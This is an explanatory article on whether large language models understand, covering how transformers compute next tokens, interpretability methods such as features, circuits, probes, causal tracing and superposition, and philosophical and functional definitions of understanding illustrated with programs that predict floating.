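# Functional definitions of understanding in language models and the dispute over what lies behind them

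## What a language model does and what is being asked about it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to follow. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write software and summarise documents, often well enough that their users say the models understand what they read. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether "understand" is the right word. Some define understanding functionally, by what a system can do with the information it has. Others add that the ability must come from the right sort of internal process, or that nothing understands the world without some experience of it.

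Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister has a peanut allergy. Several messages later, without mentioning peanuts or the allergy again, she asks whether to cook chicken satay, mushroom risotto or lentil soup when her sister comes on Sunday. The model advises against the satay because the sauce usually contains peanuts.

What would have to be true for this to count as understanding? The advice is good, but a program that had only counted which words appear near each other might also have steered her away from the satay, because "peanut" and "satay" appear close together in many recipes. Perhaps that would be enough, as long as the advice stayed good when the dish or the allergy changed. Or perhaps the advice has to come from something in the program that connects the sister, the allergy and the sauce. These options are hard to state properly without some idea of how the program calculates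 an answer from the question.

### From text to prediction

The program first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to assign every entry a probability of coming next. For example, after "The best pet is a", an opening taken from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), "dog" and "cat" should get high probabilities and "although" almost none. The software then picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

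The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which large models have many billions. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Harvard computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains that the weights start out random and change a little whenever the system processes data and gets a wrong result. His example is a program that learns to spot tumours from images that people have already sorted. A language model doesn't need people to sort its data, because the right answer is the token that came next in the text. If the model gave that token the probability p, the penalty is −log p. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. An automatic procedure works out which direction to move each weight to lower the penalty, moves it slightly,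 and goes on to the next stretch of text.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that the training task reveals little about how a trained model performs it. A model could use counts of which word tends to follow a given short run of words, something much more elaborate, or a mixture of the two, because the training penalty depends only on how good the predictions are.

### Inside the network

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a series of layers, from a dozen in small models to around a hundred in large ones. For each token the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, often thousands of entries long, which researchers call the residual stream. The list begins as a code for the token itself. Each layer then reads the list and adds to it in two steps. Writing h for the list, and leaving aside some rescaling, the steps are:

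*h* becomes *h* + attention(*h* and the lists of earlier tokens)

*h* becomes *h* + feed-forward(*h*)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head calculates, for every new text, how much to copy from each earlier token's list into the current one. The feed-forward part (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) works on one token's list at a time, responding to combinations of numbers in it and adding new ones. In the phrase "Michael Jordan plays", attention carries information about the name forward to the last word, and feed-forward layers add the association with basketball. Both steps add to the list, so whatever an early layer contributes stays available to later layers unless some component cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores into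 probabilities.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a language model's computation to a jury room where a new panel of jurors arrives every morning. Only the notes on a shared table carry over from one day to the next. Some jurors have real expertise, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the process must end in a single verdict. The table represents the residual stream, each day's panel represents a layer, and the verdict represents the next token.

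It also matters how information got into the calculation. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which developers start with random weights and train the model to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of texts, such as sample conversations, and changes those same weights. Developers of chatbots also reward whole answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, so predicting existing text is only part of the training. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, including the conversation so far, and it does not change the weights.

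In the satay case, the prompt includes the sister's allergy. If the woman deletes the conversation, the model loses that information unless the chatbot's software saved a note of it and adds the note to later prompts. She never mentioned what satay sauce contains, so if the model used that fact, it came from the weights. The advice may therefore combine a fact from the prompt with one learned in training. Success with a fact in the prompt doesn't show that the model would do as well if it had learned the same fact through fine-tuning.

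### How researchers look inside

Researchers who have a model's weights can read every number in it, but finding out what those numbers do is difficult. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, has a small vocabulary of its own.

The numbers in a model's residual stream can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A feature is a direction in that space that tracks some property or thing, and moving the point in that direction means more of that property. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it reaches its highest values only for that bridge, though other San Francisco landmarks may activate it weakly.

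A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out a procedure. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when a prompt asks for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't name, and these combine with features that favour naming a capital. Queloz and Beckmann, who take the example from work at Anthropic, point out that researchers there also traced a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

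A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal states, such as whether a sentence is about a bridge. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but it may not affect the model's output. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they strengthen, remove or replace an internal state and observe how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude ordinarily says it has no physical form when asked about it, but with the feature turned up, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and cables.

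### Four questions in one word

Someone who asks whether the model understood the woman's situation may be asking any of four questions. Does it behave competently? What process produces the behaviour? Are its internal states about anything, such as sisters or peanuts? Does it have experiences? Writers on the subject often conflate these questions. Some philosophers would say that the answer to one settles another, but that takes an argument, because the questions appear to be separate.

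Competence is the easiest to test, because one can change the allergy, hide the peanuts in a different dish or rephrase the question, and check whether the advice is still sound. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who studies how to evaluate language models, gives an example in the Harvard Gazette. When asked in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and grass so that the marble balances on top, a model answers correctly, though the question was presumably not in its training data. To Vafa, this success suggests a world model, an internal structure that mirrors some part of the world and is used for prediction. That suggestion concerns the model's internal structure rather than its behaviour, and Vafa thinks it often fails under closer inspection.

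A language model can reach the same answer by different processes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman thirty weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and prompted it to name one further symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely completion was "visual disturbances", a good answer because the signs point to preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can disturb vision. Queloz and Beckmann describe two ways the model could have reached this answer. It could have gone straight from the words of the prompt to words that often accompany them in medical texts, or it could have represented the disease as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's internal activity and found a preeclampsia feature between the prompt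 and the answer. When they suppressed this feature, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. This is fairly direct evidence of how the model reached its answer, though only for one prompt in one model.

Even if the route is a good one, a sceptic can still ask what makes the feature *about* preeclampsia, as a doctor's thought is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He thought most people would deny that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, since it knows nothing of him. Beckmann and Queloz state the doubt more technically. Any system that compresses its data efficiently will contain states that correlate with whatever generated the data, so even a very specific correlation does not establish that a state represents anything.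 They discuss stricter conditions: the state must help cause the relevant behaviour, the system must use it in a way that explains the system's success, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The ant's track fails these conditions because it arose by accident. The bridge feature arose because it helped predict text about the bridge, and some philosophers hold that such a history gives a state the function of representing. Others instead require grounding, in the sense of a connection to the things themselves. The linguist Emily Bender, for one, denies that text alone can supply it.

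Whether a language model has experiences is a further question. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to have an allergic reaction. In an essay summarised in Kiến Thức's *Vì sao AI thông minh nhưng có thể không có ý thức?*, the writer David Weinberger argues that however clever chatbots become, they lack a living body with needs and something at risk, and can describe hunger without ever going hungry. This kind of argument does not depend on test scores, and steering a bridge feature does not show whether the model experiences being steered.

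When a person says "It's raining," we assume that she knows about weather and has felt rain on her skin, as the Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen notes in the Harvard Gazette. Chen concludes that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Ordinary talk about understanding covers both the knowledge and the experience. There is seldom any reason to separate them when discussing people, but with a language model one has to say which is missing and whether it matters.

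### Who disputes the matter

Queloz and Beckmann sort the disputants into three camps, though not everyone would accept the label they are given. "Anthropomorphisers" freely apply words like "understanding" to language models. Queloz and Beckmann include here the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who published a defence of AI cognition in 2025. "Deflationists" reject the cognitive vocabulary and prefer to speak of matrix multiplication, statistics or pattern-matching. This camp includes Noam Chomsky, Gary Marcus and Bender, whose 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and others introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" to the debate. "Indifferentists" think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are what one wants, an attitude that Queloz and Beckmann think is more common in practice than in published work.

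Queloz and Beckmann reject all three positions. They answer the indifferentists with the example of a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis in an unusual case, where past scores are a poor guide. They object to the deflationists that a purely mathematical description fits a sound diagnosis and a ludicrous one equally well. A deflationist can reply that some pattern-matching tracks the real structure of a disease and some does not, and that this distinction is all the doctor needs. Queloz and Beckmann answer that anyone who draws it is still using the concept of understanding under another name. They object to the anthropomorphisers that the human concept of understanding assumes a unity behind a person's various abilities that language models lack.

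The camps do not correspond one-to-one with the four questions. An indifferentist is content with an answer about behaviour. A deflationist may accept many claims about a model's behaviour but deny that the behaviour has the right source, or that any of the model's states is about anything. Someone could also freely apply the word "understanding" to models while doubting that they feel anything.

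Researchers still disagree about whether language models understand. Early in 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that by reasonable standards generally intelligent artificial systems already exist, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, objects in the Long Now Foundation's *life intelligence consciousness* to putting "understanding" in scare quotes whenever the subject is a neural network. But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that models can appear to understand language without understanding it as humans do. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that his field is still trying to work out what it would mean for something to understand, and that there is "definitely no consensus".

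In late September 2026 the magazine *Undark* published interviews by Sara Talpos with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, a commentary on the interviews, Downes (2026) reports that most of the five regard machine and human intelligence as fundamentally different. Intelligence is not quite the same topic as understanding, but one of the proposed differences, Bender's, was that people attach meaning to words. Downes thinks the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same. He complains that the experts never explain what makes the difference, and he suspects that they cannot, because nobody has explained to them how humans attach meaning to words.

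## Definitions of understanding by what a system can do

*Yes, GPTs Actually Understand* (Miessler, 2023) gives a functional definition of understanding as "the ability to apply knowledge in new situations and contexts". To show that ChatGPT had this ability, Miessler asked it for a Faustian hero's journey about a Socratic sister and a Machiavellian mother, with a shibboleth at the centre of the plot, a three-legged dog and an ending in the style of the television comedy *Ted Lasso*. ChatGPT wrote the story, and Miessler concluded that it understood the ideas in his request. He didn't think it felt anything, and he attributed much of the disagreement to people confusing understanding with experiencing.

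The definition applies equally to people and machines, and it excludes the pupil who can only recite. But Miessler doesn't specify how far a new situation must differ from the old ones, how many cases the system has to get right, or how bad its mistakes may be. A system that has learned that ice floats on water can apply this to a glass of lemonade, a frozen pond or an iceberg, which may be three new situations or the same situation in three settings. If it predicts that an ice cube will also float in pure alcohol, it has applied its knowledge in a new situation but got the answer wrong, because alcohol is less dense than ice. His own test has the same problem. Probably nobody had asked for that particular story before, but Faust, Machiavelli and the hero's journey are all familiar subjects in the text that models learn from, and he doesn't say what sort of story would have counted as a failure.

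Nor does he say whether applying one fact is enough. Philosophers have written a good deal about that, mostly with people in mind.

### Facts and the connections between them

A person can know that it is raining by looking, without knowing why it is raining, what rain consists of or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses this example to contrast knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces, with understanding, which seems harder to acquire and concerns things with connected parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* draws a similar contrast using the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook. She could easily understand very little, but it is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot and knows almost nothing.

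For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science distrusted the notion of understanding because they associated it with the feeling of having grasped something. Carl Hempel pointed out that a bad explanation can also satisfy people. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, which made it easier to discuss the two separately.

Several things go by the name. One can understand *that* ice floats, *why* ice floats, or a whole subject, such as buoyancy. Philosophers call the understanding of a subject "objectual" understanding. In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills deals with the "why" kind, and she describes it through a list of abilities. Ice floats on water because it is less dense than water. Someone who understands this, and doesn't merely believe it on a teacher's word, can in suitable circumstances:

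- follow another person's explanation of why ice floats;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that ice will float, on learning that it is less dense than water;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, for example that ice will sink in alcohol because it is denser than alcohol;
- give the lower density as the reason, on learning that ice floats;
- find the right reason in a similar case, for example when a solid candle sinks in molten wax.

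Hills's list is far more useful to a tester than Miessler's one-line definition, because a tester can turn each item into a question. But the list doesn't specify how similar the "similar cases" must be, and it is meant for someone who already has a correct belief about the reason.

Other philosophers begin with what a person grasps when she understands something. For Jonathan Kvanvig, it is the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about a subject. Stephen Grimm suggests that the thing understood is a kind of system whose parts depend on one another. Whether ice floats, for example, depends on its density, which depends on how its molecules are arranged, which in turn depends on the temperature. Wesley Salmon and others hold that the important connections are causal. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher emphasise unification, which means bringing many facts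 under few principles. Archimedes' principle, for instance, covers ice cubes, steel ships and hot-air balloons. Beckmann and Queloz find broad agreement among these accounts despite their differences, and quote Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections".

Those who agree on this still disagree about where the connections are. Jaegwon Kim distinguished between "internalists", for whom they are logical relations among a person's own beliefs, and "externalists", for whom they are relations in the world. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs may be very coherent. Grimm calls a coherent grasp of this kind "subjective understanding", whether or not the beliefs are true, but it is doubtful that this counts as understanding. Someone who thinks an arsonist burned down his house when faulty wiring did doesn't understand why it burned down, however coherent his story is.

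A person can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs about it. Otherwise, an expert with one mistaken belief about a minor detail would understand nothing. Catherine Elgin gives the example of a seven- or eight-year-old who thinks humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child has still grasped something about evolution. This is one reason to treat understanding as a matter of degree. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, a person who is sufficiently committed to a theory understands its subject to the degree that she can use the theory, that the theory answers to the facts, and that her commitment is justified.

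### What the use of one fact amounts to

On most of these accounts, understanding buoyancy requires grasping a relation between facts, such as the relation between floating and density. Being able to use the single fact that ice floats on water is not enough. Ordinary speech suggests much the same. Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, observe that "Bob knows his phone number" is a normal remark, whereas "Bob understands his phone number" is odd unless Bob can do something more with it, such as explain how to dial it from abroad.

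A system that can use the fact that ice floats has more than a stored sentence. One might say that it *knows* that ice floats, or that it understands *that* ice floats. Some philosophers think that talk of understanding "that" something is so usually refers to either knowledge or a fuller kind of understanding. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that David Chalmers separates being able to explain a thing ("e-understanding") from being able to use it appropriately in answers and inferences ("u-understanding"), and both from the experience of understanding. A system limited to one fact about ice seems to have u-understanding, but very little of it.

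The line between a fact and its connections is not perfectly sharp. To apply "ice floats on water" to a skating pond, a system must connect the pond with water and the frozen sheet with ice, so it needs some connections between concepts even if it has none between causes. Philosophers also disagree about how different understanding is from knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, although the act of "grasping" involved may be special. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, proposes to reduce understanding a subject to understanding explanations. On either view, a system that knew only that ice floats on water would not understand buoyancy, because it would lack the explanation.

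### Three programs that answer questions about floating

Definitions of understanding written for machines are easier to compare using example machines. We can imagine three programs, each of which can recognise ice, water and other substances under any ordinary description.

The one-fact program stores the fact that ice floats on water. It correctly predicts that ice will float on any pond or drink made of water, and guesses about everything else. The table program stores 10,000 answers, one for each pairing of 100 solids with 100 liquids, which someone found by trying them all. The density program stores 200 densities and one rule, that a solid floats if it is less dense than the liquid. On request it prints the two densities it compared and the rule.

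Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, discuss a similar pair of programs, which predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of observations. EQUATION calculates the distance *d* from the time *t* and the strength of gravity *g*:

*d* = ½ *g* *t*²

In their example, LOOK-UP scores 83 per cent on a test and EQUATION scores 76 per cent, because its formula ignores air resistance. An imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding, but Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about. The same could happen with floating. A steel needle laid gently on water stays up because of surface tension, although steel is nearly eight times as dense as water. The density program would wrongly predict that the needle sinks, while the table program might have the correct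 answer.

Chen and colleagues don't choose between the two doctors, but say the dispute is about whether a test score *constitutes* understanding or is only *evidence* of it. On an "ability-based" account, understanding consists in performance, though not necessarily on one test. Even someone who cares only about abilities can prefer EQUATION, because it can answer questions about times missing from LOOK-UP's table. On a "model-based" account, understanding consists in internal properties, and EQUATION is better because it represents how distance depends on time. LOOK-UP, like the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that converses by looking up stored replies, may give the right answer without representing anything about why it is right.

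Some people would add conditions about the system's history or experience to either account. If an image classifier sorts a picture into "class 949", what it understands may depend on whether the pictures in its training set were of strawberries. A mother appeals to experience when she tells her thirteen-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is." Chen and colleagues present all these as options. They recommend that anyone who claims that a system understands something specify the system, the thing understood and the sense of "understands", because otherwise two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system understands.

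### Definitions by performance alone

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, do choose. These two computer scientists define a "scope" as a set of questions, together with the probability of each question coming up. A scoring rule gives every answer a mark from 0 to 1, and an answer that gets 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

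average score ≥ *PG*

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ *RID*

*PG* is the passing grade, for example 0.7, and *RID* is a very low limit, for example 0.001. If the scope is whether objects float in various liquids, a wrong answer about ice in olive oil would be forgivable because their densities are almost equal, but saying that an anvil floats on milk would not be. "I don't know" can score well or badly depending on the question. Someone who says it when asked for 1 + 1 doesn't understand arithmetic, but it is an excellent answer to a famous unsolved problem.

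This definition fills most of the gaps in Miessler's version. It specifies how many errors a system may make and of what kind, and the scope determines which situations count. However, testing a system against it requires many questions. Suppose one wants a system to get through 100 random questions without a ridiculous answer 95 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *RID*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95 gives a limit of about 0.0005, or one ridiculous answer in two thousand. To be 95 per cent confident that a system is below that limit, a tester would have to ask about 6,000 random questions and see no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations to reduce this number, since a good explanation implies answers to many similar questions. They judged that the language models of 2024 met the standard only in narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities.

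Some who define understanding by what a system can do hold that inspecting its internals adds nothing to what we can learn from its answers. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept. If the subject is limited to 10,000 pairings of a solid with a liquid, they have to accept that a program that looks up its answers in a table understands it. They can reply that such a limit is peculiar, because in their view natural subjects are never small, and a table for all solids and all liquids would have no end.

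Zhang and colleagues also disregard what a system is made of, but they set no pass mark. They characterise a system's understanding of something by all its outputs for the inputs that a "verifier" considers relevant. A physicist and a bartender, as verifiers, might choose different questions about ice and so reach different verdicts on the same program. A verifier can also be mistaken. For example, someone who can't tell English from French might conclude that a model understands English after watching it handle French.

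Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, grade understanding by the difficulty of what a system can do. Their definition covers only algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, and the answer is 3, the last remainder before 0.

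At Level 1 a system gets simple cases like this right. At Level 2 it can also show its steps, and at Level 3 it can write out the procedure for any input, for instance as computer code. At Level 4 it must explain the method to a particular audience or construct an example with a given property, such as 34, the number below 55 that requires the most steps when paired with 55. At Level 5 it must reason about changes to the method or its inputs, such as whether doubling one of the numbers always makes the calculation longer.

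Reid and Vempala note that a hard-coded script could reach the first three levels, and they place what they call understanding in the deeper sense at Levels 4 and 5. The density comparison is a very simple algorithm. The density program can perform it, show its steps and print its rule, which puts the program at Level 3, but it can't adapt an explanation to a child or work out what would change if the rule were different. Reid and Vempala assume that the system stores some representation of the algorithm, but they leave its form open and define understanding by what the system can do with that representation.

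### Definitions with a condition on the inside

A mechanism-based definition excludes some programs no matter how well they perform. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes one called "systematic understanding". A system understands a property of a target, such as whether a solid floats, to the extent that it meets four conditions. Part of the system must work as an adequate model of the target. This model must track the property without memorising it. Stable links, called "bridge principles", must connect the model's terms to the things they stand for. The system must be able to use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

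The ban on memorising does most to separate Freeborn from Leyton-Brown and Shoham. He makes it precise with the idea of description length, the amount of storage that something takes in its most efficient code. If *D* is the data and *H* a hypothesis about it, the hypothesis offers real compression only if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* given *H*) < *L*(*D*)

The left side is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of anything else needed to recover the data, and the right side is the length of a plain list of the data. The table program's answers are such a list, with 10,000 entries of "floats" or "sinks" that take one bit each, or 10,000 bits in total. The density program uses 200 densities at ten bits each, or 2,000 bits, plus a short rule and a list of exceptions such as the needle. Adding a new liquid requires one more number for the density program and 100 more trials for the table program.

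Freeborn requires a degree of stability as well as compression, because a system can compress its data with a rule that works only by accident. For example, an image classifier may recognise an animal by the background it usually appears against. Stability means that the prediction should stay about the same when irrelevant features change and the relevant structure does not. If the system is predicting whether an object will float, changing the colour of the liquid or the shape of the glass should make little difference.

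Systematic understanding comes in degrees too. According to Freeborn, Tycho Brahe could use his records to predict where Mars would be and had a little understanding of its orbit. Kepler had more, because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton had more still, because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force. On this view, the density program is at about Kepler's stage, with a rule that covers the cases but no explanation of why ice is less dense than water.

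Freeborn applies his definition to neural networks in general and sets language models aside for separate treatment, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world. He also requires the system to make its own derivations, so information that only an investigator's probe can extract is not enough.

Beckmann and Queloz, by contrast, wrote their definition for language models. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and associate each with a type of internal structure. A model has *conceptual* understanding when it has a feature that unites the different appearances of one thing, so that "ice", "frozen water" and a picture of an iceberg all activate it. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it has learned factual connections between features, such as between ice and floating on water, and can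 track changes. It has *principled* understanding when it no longer relies on memorised facts and has learned a compact circuit that connects them. A stricter definition could also require the circuit to be sound.

The middle tier is unusual because it counts the use of a single fact as a form of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz can credit the one-fact program with concepts and a fact, but not with a principle. They can say the same of the table program if it connects features of ice and alcohol rather than just matching strings of words. Freeborn would regard the 10,000 connections as memorisation, without any understanding of floating.

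The table below applies each definition to the question of whether a program understands which solids float on which liquids.

| Definition | One-fact program | Table program | Density program | Condition on the inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miessler | Depends how new the cases must be | Depends how new the cases must be | Yes | None |
| Hills | No | No, it has no reasons | In part: it cannot explain in its own words | A correct belief |
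| Chen and colleagues, ability-based | No | No, if the test includes unlisted pairings | Yes | None |
| Chen and colleagues, model-based | No | No | Yes | A representation of how floating depends on density |
| Leyton-Brown and Shoham | No | Yes, if the scope is the listed pairings | Yes, if ridiculous errors are rare enough | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to the verifier | Up to the verifier | Up to the verifier | None |
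| Reid and Vempala | No level | Level 1, for listed pairings | Level 3 | A stored representation of any form |
| Freeborn | No | No | Yes, to a degree | A model that compresses and does not memorise |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Concepts and one fact | Concepts and facts | Concepts, facts and a principle | Features, connections between them, and a circuit |

The density program does well on almost every line. The disagreement is mainly about the table program, and it is smaller in practice than it looks. If the questions cover every solid and liquid, the table will lack some of the answers, and the program fails by both Leyton-Brown and Shoham's standard and Freeborn's. The two standards differ when the questions are limited and the system may have seen them before, as a language model may have seen an exam in its training text. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's standard would then require new questions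 from a wider scope, while Freeborn's would also require knowing how the system reached its answers.

Examining a system's internals can't replace testing it with questions, however. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation, but who regularly misapplies the law. Most people would hesitate to say that he understands it. The same would be true of a program that stored all 200 densities but never used them.

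## How a model stores a fact and connects it to other facts

A language model can complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". It stores this fact in the effect its weights have on the residual stream when the name appears, not as a sentence. Some definitions of understanding, such as Freeborn's and that of Beckmann and Queloz, include a condition on a model's internal workings. To apply them, one has to find out how the weights produce this effect and whether the model can also use the fact as a step towards something else.

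### From the name to the sport

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the process in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The residual stream for the token "Jordan" begins as a code for that word alone, which could mean a river, a country or a different person. An attention head then copies in the information that the previous token was "Michael". The residual stream now holds the sum of both pieces of information, and the feed-forward layers respond to the combination.

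One can write a feed-forward layer, slightly simplified, as a sum over its neurons:

feed-forward(*h*) = Σ *f*(*kᵢ* · *h* − *bᵢ*) *vᵢ*

Here *kᵢ* is the pattern that neuron *i* responds to, and *kᵢ* · *h* measures how much of that pattern the list *h* contains. The function *f* turns anything below the threshold *bᵢ* into roughly zero, and the amount above the threshold determines how much of *vᵢ* the neuron adds to the list. Suppose a neuron's pattern gives one point for "this token is Jordan" and one for "the previous token is Michael", and its threshold is 1.5. "Michael Jordan" scores 2, which is 0.5 above the threshold, so the neuron adds half of *vᵢ*, which might point towards basketball. "Michael Jackson" and "River Jordan" score 1 each, so it adds nothing. This is why Nanda compares these layers to a database lookup, although real models spread the work over many neurons.

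At the token "Jordan", the layers also add other things connected with him, such as Chicago. The calculation has not yet reached "plays the sport of", so nothing indicates which fact will be needed. Nanda concludes that the model must look up everything it has on Jordan and retrieve the relevant part later. At the token "of", attention heads copy the sport from the information gathered at "Jordan", and the last layers turn it into a high score for "basketball".

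Beckmann and Queloz use this link between Jordan and basketball to illustrate their middle tier of understanding.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing in their 2022 paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to find where a model stores a fact. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded its internal states. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors that represent "Space Needle", so that the model answered wrongly. They put the recorded states back one at a time to see which of them restored "Seattle". Some of the effective states were near the end of the prompt. The others were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where the feed-forward layers contributed most of the effect.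 This fits Nanda's account of Michael Jordan.

Meng and colleagues then changed facts. Let *W* be the matrix of weights that produces a feed-forward layer's output, and let *k* be the pattern, scaled to length 1, that the subject's name produces there. A simplified version of their edit is

*W*′ = *W* + *u* *k*ᵀ

When the new matrix receives *k*, it gives the old output plus *u*. Its output for any pattern at right angles to *k* stays the same. By choosing a suitable *u*, the researchers could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. How this edit affects the model's other answers is a separate question.

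In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested whether the edit worked because tracing had found the right layer. They compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found almost no relation. They could often edit a fact in a layer where tracing had found little, and knowing which layer they had edited predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

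A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same list. An edit can therefore insert "Rome" at any of several layers, even if other layers normally supply "Paris". Meng and colleagues' next method, published as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spread each change over several layers and could insert thousands of facts at once. A successful edit shows that researchers can change the answer at that layer, but it is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

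### Directions and superposition

In Nanda's account, the feed-forward layers add a direction for Jordan that represents basketball. He argues it should be the same direction for every basketball player, because many circuits may produce the concept and many others may use it, which makes a shared format efficient, like a standard interface in a large piece of software. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, then *v* · *h* is the strength of the feature in the list *h*. Researchers strengthen the feature by adding a multiple of *v*, which changes *h* to *h* + *αv*.

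A neuron usually responds to several unrelated things rather than to a single feature, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a model packs more features into a space than the space has independent dimensions.

A flat surface, for example, has room for only two directions at right angles, but three will fit if they are 120 degrees apart. Suppose they stand for basketball, Chicago and rivers. If only basketball is active, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. If basketball and Chicago are both active, each reads 0.5, which is weaker but still clear, and rivers reads −1. If all three are active, they cancel out and the model loses all of them. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

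A longer list of numbers can hold many more features. In 10,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If 100 other features are active at equal strength, their overlaps partly cancel, and the total disturbance is typically about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, compared with a strength of 1 for the feature itself. A model can therefore have far more features than dimensions if it can tolerate a little noise.

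Because of superposition, researchers can't find the features by examining neurons one by one. They often use a sparse autoencoder instead, a second network that learns to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Templeton and colleagues identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz report that one feature, which Templeton and colleagues associated with transit infrastructure, was active for trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Researchers choose such labels by looking at the texts and pictures that activate a feature and deciding what these have in common.

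### Testing what a feature represents

Researchers check a feature's label by testing its sensitivity and specificity, as Templeton and colleagues did for their Golden Gate Bridge feature. Even an indirect phrase such as "the colored bridge in SF" activates the feature, which shows sensitivity. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also have passed that test, so the researchers checked specificity too and found that only this bridge produced the feature's highest values.

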